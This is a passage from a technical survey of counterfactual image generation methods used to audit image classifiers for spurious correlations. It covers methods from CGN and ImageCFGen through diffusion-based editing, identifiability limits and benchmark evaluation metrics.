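When an object is small, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture network's output still contains large areas of background. The likely cause is the fixed size of the texture squares, since a square wider than the bird must include some of its surroundings. Sauer and Geiger suggest adapting the size of the squares to the object. Bagad and colleagues found the same problem with kites (the birds) in the sky and with skiers on snow.

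This fault could mislead an auditor. A mushroom with "kite texture" might come out sky blue. If the classifier labels it "kite", the auditor will conclude that the classifier relies on the bird's texture, when it may be relying on the sky.

Large objects cause the opposite problem. The background network has to fill a large gap and can leave part of the object behind, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger consider this harmless because the new object will cover what is left. That holds if the new object is large enough and in the same place, but a small mushroom might not cover the snout.

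In their replication, Bagad and colleagues also found poor foregrounds for intricate textures such as crossword puzzles, and poor results for crowded scenes such as a confectionery shop. In another replication, Ankit and colleagues found pictures of cliff dwellings and American chameleons in which the object had disappeared. But separating shape, texture and background sometimes helps. BigGAN occasionally generates an elephant with too many legs, and the CGN's version can lack the extra ones, perhaps because the shape network learns a typical outline for each class.

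Sauer and Geiger warn that the approach assumes a clear division between one main object and its background. This assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for many medical images. In a chest X-ray, for example, the heart, ribs and lungs overlap, and removing the "object" wouldn't leave a meaningful background. An auditor of a medical classifier would need different factors and a different rule for combining them. The fixed combination rule is crucial to the CGN, so replacing it is a large part of the task.

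### Generating images when factors are confounded

*SKDCGN* (Ambekar, Tafuro and colleagues, 2022), one of the first direct successors to the CGN, reduces the computation needed by replacing the large BigGAN copy in each mechanism with a much smaller network. The small networks learn to reproduce the outputs of an already trained CGN, so the user doesn't need to know how the original training worked. The three factors are still shape, texture and background.

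In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) object to the fixed list of factors because some attributes, such as hair colour, don't fit under shape, texture or background. Their method, CONIC, can change any labelled attribute, even when hidden common causes link it closely to another.

Suppose almost all red digits are sevens. CONIC collects the few red digits that aren't sevens and trains a network to turn them into red sevens. A second network turns each result back into the original digit, and a loss on the difference between this reconstruction and the original discourages unnecessary changes. Two further networks check that the digit has changed and the colour hasn't. Once trained, the first network can turn a green nine into a green seven, a combination that is rare in the data.

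In tests with a 95% correlation between digits and their colours or textures, CONIC ran in one to three minutes, while a CGN took more than 100. Classifiers trained with CONIC's images correctly labelled 66–92% of test digits, against 42–48% with the CGN's. These tests were difficult for a CGN because the digits 0 to 4 were always thin and 5 to 9 always thick. Thickness is part of the mask, so a CGN can't use its separate labels to vary thickness independently of the digit. However, CONIC needs attribute labels and at least some exceptions to the correlation. A CGN needs only class labels, and it produced combinations that never occurred in its training data.

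Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, ask how many factors a generator has to change to break a spurious correlation. They assume that hidden common causes link the factors and that no factor causes another. The confounding between factors Z_i and Z_j is then 2·I(Z_i; Z_j), where I is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. For two equally common digits and two colours, with each digit in its usual colour 95% of the time, the confounding is about 1.43 bits. It falls to zero if the generator draws the digit at random regardless of colour.

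A CGN draws all of its factors independently, which Reddy, Bachu and colleagues call unnecessary and inefficient. They are right if the only aim is to separate the true label from everything else, but an auditor often also wants to know which of the other factors the classifier uses. If only the digit is drawn independently, its colour can still be correlated with the background colour, and the auditor can't separate their effects. Drawing every factor independently removes that correlation.

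The choice of generator also matters. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues applied the same single intervention using several types of generator. A classifier trained with pictures from a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps, reached 73.8% accuracy on digits with coloured backgrounds. With pictures from a generator of the same general type as BigGAN, accuracy was 41.0%, below the 50.1% reached by training without generated pictures.

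### Layers and text prompts in 2025 and 2026

Recent image generators use the CGN's combining rule on a larger scale. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (2025) splits a picture into a variable number of layers, each with colours and an opacity map α. It rebuilds the picture from the bottom layer upwards:

C_i = α_i·RGB_i + (1 − α_i)·C_{i−1}, with C_0 = 0.

If there are two layers and the bottom one is fully opaque, C_1 is the background b. The second step then gives α_2·RGB_2 + (1 − α_2)·b, which is the CGN's rule with α_2 as the mask. With more layers, an image can have more than one main object.

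Other systems generate layers from a written description instead of splitting an existing picture. *LimeCross* (2026) reviews both kinds and notes that some produce only a foreground and a background, while others produce many layers at once. *PixelART* (2026) describes splitting a picture as two tasks: assigning the visible pixels to layers and filling in what the upper layers hide. The CGN's background network does the second task.

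Layer quality is improving. *UniWorld-Design* (2026) reports 37% less colour error per layer and 63% fewer blank layers than Qwen-Image-Layered. *FastLayered* (2026) describes an earlier system, LayerDecomp, that preserves effects such as shadows when it separates an object from its background. The paper also notes that Qwen-Image-Layered needs more computation as the number of layers grows.

These systems are design and editing tools that divide a scene into objects rather than into causes such as shape and texture. A cow's layer contains both its outline and its hide, so an auditor can place the cow on sand but needs another generator to give it an elephant's skin.

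A written prompt can request that combination, but the result may instead resemble what is common in the training data. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested this with 113 rare pairs of concepts, each matched with a common pair. An AI model judged whether each picture contained both concepts in the right relationship. The generators did well on the common pairs and consistently worse on the rare ones.

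*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces the problem by separating the object from its background and extracting its outline, so that an unusual attribute can be added without distorting the shape. With the generator SDXL, this raised the two texture scores from 75.0 and 73.5 to 84.5 and 79.5. Auditors most need the rare combinations that are still difficult to generate, because spurious correlations don't hold in them. If a generator adds grass when prompted for a cow on sand, a classifier that labels the image "cow" may still be relying on the background.

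## Changing one factor in a given photograph

A counterfactual generative network can edit only its own pictures, because it needs the random numbers that produced them. Nobody has those numbers for a photograph, so an auditor must first infer them from the picture.

### Three steps on a handwritten digit

A small picture of a handwritten digit has two measured attributes, stroke thickness and brightness (intensity). Suppose thicker strokes come out brighter, and three equations describe the picture.

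- thickness := u_t
- intensity := 2 · thickness + u
- image := g(thickness, intensity, u_x)

The noise u covers everything else that affects brightness, such as the pressure of the pen. The image noise u_x covers the rest of the picture, such as the curve of the stroke. The digit has thickness 3 and intensity 7, and we want to know how it would have looked with thickness 5.

1. *Abduction* infers the noise. The second equation gives u = 7 − 2 · 3 = 1. A neural network has to estimate u_x from the picture and its attributes.
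2. *Action* changes the model. The equation for thickness becomes thickness := 5.
3. *Prediction* recomputes everything that depends on thickness. The intensity becomes 2 · 5 + 1 = 11, and the image generator g receives thickness 5, intensity 11 and the old u_x.

If we drew a new value of u instead of keeping 1, the intensity would be 10 plus a random number, and we would get an interventional image of some thick digit. If we thickened the stroke but left the intensity at 7, we would implicitly change u to −3, as though the writer had also pressed much more lightly. Setting the intensity directly to 11 would leave the thickness at 3, because changing an effect doesn't alter its cause.

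The arithmetic for the attributes is easy once the equations are known. Estimating the image noise u_x is hard because it can have thousands of dimensions and nobody has a formula for g. The methods that follow differ mainly in how they estimate u_x.

### Deep structural causal models

In 2020, Nick Pawlowski, Daniel Coelho de Castro and Ben Glocker introduced *deep structural causal models*, in which neural networks learn the equations of a given causal graph. For the attributes they used normalising flows, which are networks that can run backwards and so return the exact noise. For the image they used a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder takes z and the attributes a, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues write the resulting image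 equation as

x = μ(z, a) + σ(z, a) · ε.

The image noise therefore has two parts, z and ε. The encoder estimates z, and solving the equation for ε gives ε = (x − μ)/σ. If a pixel is 0.80 and the decoder predicts a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then ε = 2. If the decoder predicts a mean of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04 for the new attributes, the counterfactual pixel is 0.90 + 0.04 · 2 = 0.98.

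When the attributes are unchanged, these equations return the original picture exactly, because ε contains whatever the decoder failed to reproduce. But this can also spoil an edit, for example when ε contains traces of a pair of glasses that the edit was meant to remove.

The 2020 models handled only low-resolution pictures. Their designers kept σ close to zero to make training easier. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say this partly explains why pictures generated from random noise looked poor.

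### ImageCFGen

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, which produced more realistic pictures at the time. Its generator is trained to turn random noise into pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The generator normally can't turn a photograph back into noise, so Dash and colleagues trained an encoder alongside it to do this. Their discriminator receives the attributes together with either a real photograph and the encoder's estimate of its noise, or a generated picture and the noise that produced it. The encoder and generator can reliably prevent the discriminator from telling these two cases apart only if each roughly reverses the other.

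Their method, ImageCFGen, then fits in one line:

x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).

The encoder E infers the noise from the photograph x and its attributes a. The causal model of the attributes then changes a into a_c by applying the intervention to one attribute and updating the attributes that causally depend on it. The generator G produces the counterfactual image x_c from the same noise and a_c.

The first encoder reproduced photographs badly, so the team switched to a more powerful generator. After training the generator, they froze it and fine-tuned the encoder to reduce the error in both the reconstructed picture and the recovered noise. These changes cut the mean squared error of the reconstructions from 0.177 to 0.103.

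The user supplies the causal graph, and the program estimates the equations from data. In the main experiments on CelebA's celebrity faces, the attributes include black, blond and brown hair, pale skin and bangs. The graph has an arrow from each attribute to the image and none between attributes, so intervening on hair colour changes nothing else in a_c. Dash and colleagues left gender out because inconsistent social perceptions of it make a causal graph hard to define. A second graph adds arrows from "young" to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline.

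The equations in this second graph are conditional probabilities, and abduction is less exact with them than with thickness and intensity. Suppose 5% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair, and each person has a noise value u spread evenly between 0 and 1. One equation that fits these frequencies makes hair grey if u is below 0.05 in youth or below 0.60 in old age. A young person with brown hair must then have a u of at least 0.05, so the chance of grey hair after ageing is 0.55/0.95, or about 58%. A young person who is already grey stays grey. An equation that instead made old people grey when u is at least 0.40 would fit the same frequencies, but it would raise the 58% to 63% and give the grey-haired young person brown hair in old age. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual needs the true equations, and assume that the data are enough to determine them.

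#### Comparison with the 2020 method

On handwritten digits, the two methods did about equally well. After an intervention on thickness, the median error in thickness was 0.408 for ImageCFGen and 0.253 for the deep structural causal model. For intensity, the errors were 10.7 and 12.5. When ImageCFGen changed which digit a picture showed, a separate classifier recognised the requested digit 97.3% of the time.

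On faces, ImageCFGen appeared clearly better than the older method, which in the published examples changed hair and skin colour only partially and failed to add bangs. This comparison rests on visual inspection. Dash and colleagues also had to build the face version of the older method themselves, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

They also showed 66 people ten pairs of images, each with a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and asked which image in each pair had been edited. The average score was 5.15 out of 10, about the same as guessing. The edits evidently left few visible traces beyond those of the reconstruction, but this test didn't compare the images with real photographs.

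#### Why the baseline is a reconstruction

When ImageCFGen runs with the original attributes, it produces the reconstruction x_r = G(E(x, a), a), which resembles the photograph but doesn't match it exactly. Suppose a classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.60, the reconstruction 0.52 and the counterfactual image x_c, with pale skin, 0.66. Changing the attribute then raised the score by 0.14, from 0.52 to 0.66. Comparing x_c with the photograph would show an increase of only 0.06, because passing the face through the encoder and generator lowered the score by 0.08. Dash and colleagues therefore compare x_c with x_r, which share the same noise and differ only in the attributes given to the generator.

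This limits the audit to describing how the classifier treats reconstructed faces. If the encoder discards fine skin texture that the classifier relies on, the texture is missing from both pictures and the comparison can't reveal its effect.

### Auditing an "attractiveness" classifier

CelebA includes a label for whether annotators considered a face attractive. Dash and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it, sampled 10,000 test photographs and made seven edits to each, skipping faces that already had the edited attribute. To measure the classifier's bias towards an edit, they compared its label for each reconstruction with its label for the counterfactual image. The bias is the share of all tested faces that went from "not attractive" to "attractive", minus the share that went the other way, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They treated values above 0.05 or below −0.05 as significant.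 For comparison, they also mirrored and brightened the photographs.

| Edit | Labels that changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
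| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Mirroring | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightening | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

The paper's text and table give opposite directions for blond hair with pale skin, and the bias of 0.073 agrees with the table.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the classifier is biased on both skin and hair colour, but the evidence for skin is much stronger. Every edit that includes pale skin is above their threshold, while no hair colour alone reaches it. Adding pale skin to a hair-colour edit raises the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.12 for brown and 0.09 for blond. In a separate ranking of attributes, pale skin had the largest positive influence on the "attractive" label and baldness the largest negative.

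Brightening changed more labels than any other edit, but its bias is almost zero because the changes went about equally in both directions. Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute wouldn't change how it treats a given person. Zero bias doesn't guarantee this, because changing the attribute could reverse the labels of a fifth of people and still produce zero bias if half of them gained the label and half lost it.

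With the second graph, making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087. These figures include the effects of any grey hair, glasses or receding hairline that the causal model added or removed.

To reduce the bias, the team fine-tuned the classifier with an extra penalty. The new loss is

BCE(y, f(x)) + λ · MSE(s(x_r), s(x_c)),

where BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong label and s is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability. The second term is the squared difference between the scores of a reconstruction and its counterfactual image, so the classifier pays for reacting to the edit. With λ = 1, the bias towards pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032 with black hair and from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair. With blond hair it went from 0.077 to −0.041. Accuracy slipped only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

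All the remaining biases are below the threshold, but they were measured with images from the same generator that supplied the training pairs. The classifier may have learned to ignore the way ImageCFGen draws pale skin, and could still react to pale skin in photographs. Dash and colleagues describe the method as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

### Hierarchical autoencoders

In 2023, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues returned to autoencoders with a much more powerful design. Their encoder describes a picture with many layers of noise variables, and the decoder builds the picture up through these layers. With this design, they produced sharp counterfactual brain scans and chest X-rays at 192 × 192 pixels, compared with 28 × 28 for typical images of handwritten digits.

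The image equation has two versions. In the first, the layers are pure noise, independent of the attributes, and stay fixed during an edit, as in the 2020 models. In the second, the layers depend on the attributes and mediate their effect on the image. An intervention therefore changes the layers too, and the program has to infer new ones. To keep the person or digit recognisable, it blends the values expected under the new attributes with those inferred from the original image. This version can separate direct from indirect effects on the image.

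In both versions, a generator's images may match the given attributes when it starts from random noise but not when it starts from noise inferred from a picture, because that noise may still contain the old attributes. To prevent this easily overlooked failure, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained a predictor for each attribute. They then fine-tuned the generator so that the predictors would detect the requested attributes in its counterfactual images, with a constraint to keep it from getting worse at modelling ordinary pictures.

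When the class of a digit was changed, the first version produced the requested digit 99.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the 2020 method. A different training setting raised the 2020 method's rate to 97.9% but increased its errors in intensity. The 2020 method remained slightly more accurate when the intervention was on thickness itself. On brain scans, when the intervention was on the volume of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities), fine-tuning reduced the error in that volume from about 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres.

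These improvements on the scans were measured with the same predictors used in fine-tuning, so they are hard to trust fully. A generator can get the intended prediction by adding marks that mean little to a person. *Causal-Adapter* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such artefacts in the hierarchical model's faces. They should concern an auditor because the classifier under test might also respond to them.

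### Diffusion models and semantic abduction

One variant of the diffusion model adds no new randomness between its denoising steps, so the steps can run backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it. Researchers call this *inversion*. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use inversion to infer the image noise. They run the steps backwards with the original attributes, change the attributes through the causal model, and run the steps forwards with the new ones.

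The noise map recovered this way has the same layout as the picture and mostly records low-level structure. It doesn't reliably preserve higher-level features, such as the character of a face, because every step modifies the map. Rasal and colleagues therefore add *semantic abduction*, in which an encoder summarises the photograph in a second noise variable, z, that stays fixed and influences every step.

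Diffusion models also tend to ignore the attributes they receive. The usual remedy is *guidance*. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the new attributes and once without any, and the program uses

e(none) + ω · [e(new attributes) − e(none)].

With ω = 2, the attributes have twice their normal influence on the estimate. A larger ω makes the requested change more reliable but makes the person less recognisable.

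Semantic abduction reduces this conflict but does not remove it. With ω = 2, Rasal and colleagues added or removed smiles in small face pictures. Using z kept the edited faces more similar to the originals, lowering the perceptual distance between them from 0.139 to 0.066. But it also lowered the score for whether the smile changed as requested, from 99.1 to 94.9 out of 100. A third technique, *dynamic abduction*, adjusts the "no attributes" input at each step so that the forward path stays close to the backward one. It preserves backgrounds and hairstyles better, but the program must repeat the adjustment for each photograph.

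A method can also preserve the original image well because it fails to make the requested change. On digits, an earlier diffusion method from 2022 was among the best at preserving the original, but it produced the requested digit only 17% of the time. Semantic abduction with mild guidance did so 97% of the time.

The choice of factors still matters with these stronger generators. In the face experiments, where the causal graph has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth, changing the smile at first sometimes also removed a person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the data. They reduced the problem by giving the generator four more attributes (gender, lipstick, baldness and hats) and holding them fixed. Their method also assumes that z is the right summary of a face, although different values of z can explain the same photographs equally well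 and lead to different counterfactual images.

### Adapters for text-to-image models

Rasal and colleagues train a diffusion model for each dataset. Tong and colleagues instead start with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They leave its weights unchanged and attach a smaller network, the adapter, which feeds corrections into the model. Training takes less than a day on one graphics card, and each counterfactual image takes 5 to 7 seconds to generate.

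The attributes enter through the prompt. A face gets a prompt of the form "a human is @ and *", in which each symbol stands for one attribute. The program represents attribute i by

v_i = c_i + g_i(y_i),

where c_i is a learned vector for the attribute and g_i converts its value y_i into a vector that shifts c_i. This makes it possible to specify a number, such as the volume of the ventricles, which is hard to express in words. An additional loss pushes the vectors of different attributes apart. Without these two measures, giving a woman a beard also made the rest of her face more masculine.

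On CelebA, the adapter produced much more realistic pictures than the hierarchical autoencoder. Its score for making the requested change was higher for beards (52 against 44) but lower for age (59 against 65).

Because the causal model is separate from the image generator, the user can replace the graph without retraining the generator. Tong and colleagues tested this on drawings of a lamp, a pendulum and its shadow. After an intervention on the lamp, the average error in the shadow's length was 0.051 with the correct graph, 0.104 with a wrong one and 0.235 with none. Without a graph, moving the lamp sometimes moved the pendulum too. But on brain scans, the error in ventricle volume was about 0.03 in all three cases, so an auditor couldn't have used that error to detect the wrong graph.

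The paper's printed algorithm also draws new noise for the attributes during the action step. Following it literally would give our digit an intensity of 10 plus a random number instead of 11. For faces and brain scans, Tong and colleagues modelled the attribute equations with normalising flows, which can recover the original noise.

### How text-guided editing differs

An ordinary image editor takes a photograph and an instruction such as "make this person older". It may well add grey hair, because grey hair and old age often occur together in its training data. But the user can't see or change the assumptions behind that edit, and the editor can't distinguish a consequence of ageing from something that merely accompanies old age in photographs. With such an editor, the user would have to request both thickness 5 and intensity 11 for the handwritten digit, and would need the causal model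 to calculate the intensity.

The result of an edit also depends on the wording. Tong and colleagues tested an editing method that inverts a photograph using a written description of it. With one description, the word "aged" made the face look older but "old" didn't, and with another description the reverse happened. One successful edit with "old" also added glasses, while another didn't. An auditor who used these pictures could mistake an effect of glasses for an effect of age.

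The team also compared the adapter with three recent general-purpose editors on a sample of CelebA faces. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a separate classifier detected the requested change.

| Method | Age | Gender | Beard | Baldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Adapter | 72 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62 | 90 | 92 | 94 |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 34 | 46 | 88 | 76 |
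| Nano Banana 2 | 44 | 68 | 86 | 94 |

The adapter did best on age and gender and worst on beards and baldness. Its advantage on age may come partly from training on CelebA's own labels for "young". The text-guided editors could also change related attributes to match an edit. After a change of gender, the classifier found a beard present or absent as expected in 96% of the adapter's pictures and 100% of Nano Banana 2's. A causal graph therefore doesn't guarantee a better picture. It mainly helps an auditor by making the assumption about what should change along with the chosen factor explicit and adjustable.

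### Editing without inferring the image noise

In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) question whether inversion should be called abduction. Abduction infers the noise terms of a stated causal model, whereas inversion only finds some input from which a generator reproduces the picture. The two are the same if the generator was trained as the causal model's image equation. If the generator is a frozen text-to-image model, the recovered noise is not guaranteed to describe the person independently of their attributes.

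They therefore keep abduction for the attributes and drop it for the image. The method uses a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that predicts at each moment the direction in which a noisy picture should move to become a clean one. The program adds random noise to the photograph and uses the model to predict two directions, one for the original attributes and one for the new ones. It then moves the photograph by the difference between them, averaged over several random draws of noise, and repeats the process in small steps. If the attributes haven't changed, the two directions are identical and the photograph doesn't change. The only loss comes from compressing the picture for the model and decompressing it afterwards, so the baseline stays closer to the photograph than a reconstruction made by inversion.

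Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared editing with and without inversion, using the same frozen model, Stable Diffusion 3. For changes of age on CelebA, the two approaches were about equally successful, and the images made without inversion were far closer to the originals, with a perceptual distance of 0.078 against 0.369. But for changes in baldness, the score for making the requested change was only 0.04 out of 1 without inversion, compared with 0.41 with it. The team suggests that the model's training data included too few bald people for it to respond to the request.

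The researchers also tested the two methods on brain scans, requesting much larger ventricles. Inversion produced 82.1% of the requested increase on average, compared with 46.8% for the inversion-free method, but it badly distorted 15 of 273 scans, while the other method distorted none. When the researchers enlarged the ventricles and then restored them to their original size, the distance between the restored scan and the original was 0.43 with inversion and 0.05 without.

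The balance depends on the generator. With equal computation and a smaller model trained from scratch on CelebA, the inversion-free method made all four requested changes more successfully. That model also produced similar-looking faces for many different photographs, a fault that neither the success score nor the perceptual distance detected.

An incomplete edit can make a classifier look less sensitive than it is. If a diagnostic score rises by 0.10 when the ventricles have grown by only 46.8% of the requested amount, the full change might raise it by about 0.21, assuming the score responds proportionally. The auditor should therefore measure how much of the requested change the edit made before interpreting the classifier's response. A counterfactual image must also, by definition, keep the noise terms the same. The inversion-free program never estimates the image noise, so the user has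 to assume that an image close to the original has preserved it.

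## Checking whether a counterfactual image is right

A counterfactual image can't be compared with a real photograph of the counterfactual, because none can be taken. When an image editor makes a face look older, for example, there is no picture of the same person at that older age on the same day and in the same light. Researchers therefore have to judge the edit without knowing the right answer, and collecting more data doesn't solve this problem.

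### Two models that fit the same data

Let X and U be independent fair coins, and let Y be a yes-or-no factor. In one model, Y := U. In another, Y := X xor U, so Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. Under both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y makes up a quarter of the data. An experiment that sets X can't distinguish the models either, because in both of them Y is 1 half the time after do(X = 0) and after do(X = 1).

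Suppose we observe X = 0 and Y = 0, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 1. Abduction gives U = 0 in both models, so the answer is 0 with Y := U and 1 with Y := X xor U. Whatever we observe, changing X never changes Y in the first model and always changes it in the second.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, give a version with faces, where X is age and Y is whether the person smiles. Either age has no effect on smiling, or ageing a face always switches the smile on or off. Both models produce the same collection of photographs. (The printed example ends by calling their answers "the same", evidently a misprint for "not the same".)

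If a classifier labels every smiling face "friendly", ageing the faces changes none of its labels under the first model. Under the second, it changes all of them, with half gaining the label "friendly" and half losing it. The average effect of age is zero under both models, so an auditor can find the average without knowing which model is true, but needs to know that to explain the label of a particular photograph.

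### What the data and the graph leave open

Pan and Bareinboim prove two general results. They assume that each labelled factor has finitely many values, that the image depends on these factors and on noise, and that a perfect labeller could read the factors off the image. They put no limit on the form of the equations, and they allow hidden common causes.

- Images and their labels almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images. Two models can match all the data and still disagree about the edits.
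- Adding the correct causal graph doesn't solve the problem. For any graph, there are models that agree with it and with all the data but produce different counterfactual images.

The smile is one reason for the second result. It has no label, so it isn't a factor in the graph, and the graph can't rule out that age affects it. Labelled factors are a problem too. In the paper's invented population, age affects hair colour, and 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. We want to know the chance that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old.

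If 20 of 100 men are grey when young and 40 would be grey when old, the chance that a man who isn't grey when young would be grey when old depends on how the two groups overlap. If early greying is unrelated to late greying, the chance is 40%. If all 20 would also be grey when old, the other 20 grey old men come from the remaining 80, so the chance is 25%. If none of the 20 would be grey when old, all 40 come from the 80, and the chance is 50%. The data and the graph fit all three cases.

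Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for an answer within the possible range. The user names the labelled factors that matter, called the care set. A generator is *counterfactually consistent* for this set if it reproduces the distribution of images and labels exactly and if the probabilities it gives to the factors in the set after an edit lie within the range that the data and graph allow. They prove that any generator that fits the data and obeys the graph is counterfactually consistent. In the example, a consistent generator must keep the man male every time and give him grey hair in 25–50% of cases. An editor that changes only his age fails because it never gives him grey hair.

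They tested this on coloured digits, some with a blue bar above them, for which they knew the true equations. When the edit turned a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit had to stay red and the bar had to disappear at least 66% of the time. Their generator met both requirements, and the three other methods did not. One of these, the counterfactual generative network, kept the bar because it doesn't model causal links between factors. But when the edit removed the bar from a green 1, which should change nothing else, that network was exactly right.

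The guarantee doesn't cover unlabelled factors such as the smile. It also requires a correct graph and a perfect fit to the data, which a trained network can only approximate.

#### Buying an exact answer with an assumption

Stronger assumptions can narrow the range to a single answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the image equation preserves ranks. For a single number such as brightness, preserving ranks means that a digit brighter than 70% of thin digits would, if made thick, be brighter than 70% of thick ones. The paper extends this idea to images with *optimal transport*, which matches noise to images in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between them. Under some further technical conditions, this matching is unique, and so is the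 counterfactual image.

The method was tested on points on ellipses. Given one point, the model had to predict where that point would have been at every other angle, which traces out the ellipse. Its average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier model without the rank condition.

The rank condition would exclude Y := X xor U, because raising U from 0 to 1 lowers Y when X is 1. But we can't tell from photographs whether the condition holds. In the grey hair example, preserving ranks means that everyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old, which gives an exact answer of 25%. That answer would be wrong for Pan and Bareinboim's invented population, where the true value is 40%.

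### Five tests

Since researchers can't compare an edit with the true counterfactual image, they check properties that a correct edit should have. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from axioms that hold in every causal model. Let F(x, a, a*) be the image that a program produces from a photograph x, its attributes a and the new attributes a*.

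- *Composition* is the distance between x and F(x, a, a). If the attributes don't change, the picture shouldn't either. Researchers often repeat this empty edit ten times to make small errors visible.
- *Reversibility* is the distance between x and F(F(x, a, a*), a*, a), the picture after an edit and its reversal.
- *Effectiveness* measures whether the edit happened. A separately trained predictor estimates the attribute from the edited image, and the test compares this estimate with the requested value.

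Two further tests draw on how people judge edited pictures. *Realism* usually means the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on ImageNet converts every real and every edited image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the two sets:

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average lists, C₁ and C₂ describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The result is 0 if the averages and variation match.

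*Minimality* asks whether the edit changed only what it should. One measure is the counterfactual latent divergence (CLD),

log(w₁·exp(p₁) + w₂·exp(p₂)).

Here p₁ is the share of real images with the new attribute value that are at least as close to the original as the edited image is, and p₂ is the share of real images with the old value that are at least as far from the original as the edited image is. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the attribute, and a separate autoencoder supplies the distances. Lower scores are better.

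These tests can't show which of the two models of smiling is right. Under either one, an empty edit changes nothing, reversing the edit restores the original smile, and the edited face has the requested age and looks as realistic as a real one. The model that leaves the smile alone would score higher on a minimality test, even if the other model were true. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore warn that good scores on the first three tests are no evidence of causal validity.

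### The 2024 benchmark and later scores

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) compared three types of image generator on handwritten digits, CelebA faces and brain scans: a plain autoencoder, a hierarchical autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. All three used normalising flows for the attribute equations. The team did not measure reversibility because some edits can't be undone even in principle.

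The table shows results for faces, using a causal graph in which age and gender affect beards and baldness. It also includes the later scores that *Causal-Adapter* reports for its text-to-image method on the same task. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Test | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | Adversarial network | Causal-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
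| Composition (perceptual distance, lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| Effectiveness, age (F1, higher is better) | 0.350 | 0.654 | 0.413 | 0.585 |
| Effectiveness, gender | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Effectiveness, beard | 0.296 | 0.441 | 0.233 | 0.521 |
| Effectiveness, baldness | 0.412 | 0.611 | 0.492 | 0.588 |
| Realism (FID, lower is better) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 8.2 |
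| Minimality (CLD, lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.304 | 0.310 |

The hierarchical autoencoder did best of the original three models on most tests and datasets. It produced the requested digit 97.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the plain autoencoder and 45.1% for the adversarial network. But it failed when Melistas and colleagues tried it on faces at 256 × 256 pixels instead of 64 × 64.

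The choice of distance matters when measuring composition. On faces, the three generators had nearly the same pixel-by-pixel error, between 121 and 128. The hierarchical autoencoder did much better than the other two on perceptual distance, which compares visual patterns detected by a neural network. This matched what the team saw in the pictures.

Later methods have improved on most of these scores. On higher-quality face photographs, *Causal-Adapter* reports an average pixel error of 0.049 after adding or removing glasses and then undoing the edit, compared with 0.185 for the diffusion method of Rasal and colleagues. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared their 2025 model with the hierarchical autoencoder on chest X-rays. After edits to recorded race, a predictor's score for separating the groups differed from its score on real scans by 8.64 points with the autoencoder and 0.05 points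 with the new model. The new model did worse on age edits, which added 0.84 years to the predictor's usual error, compared with 0.45 years for the autoencoder.

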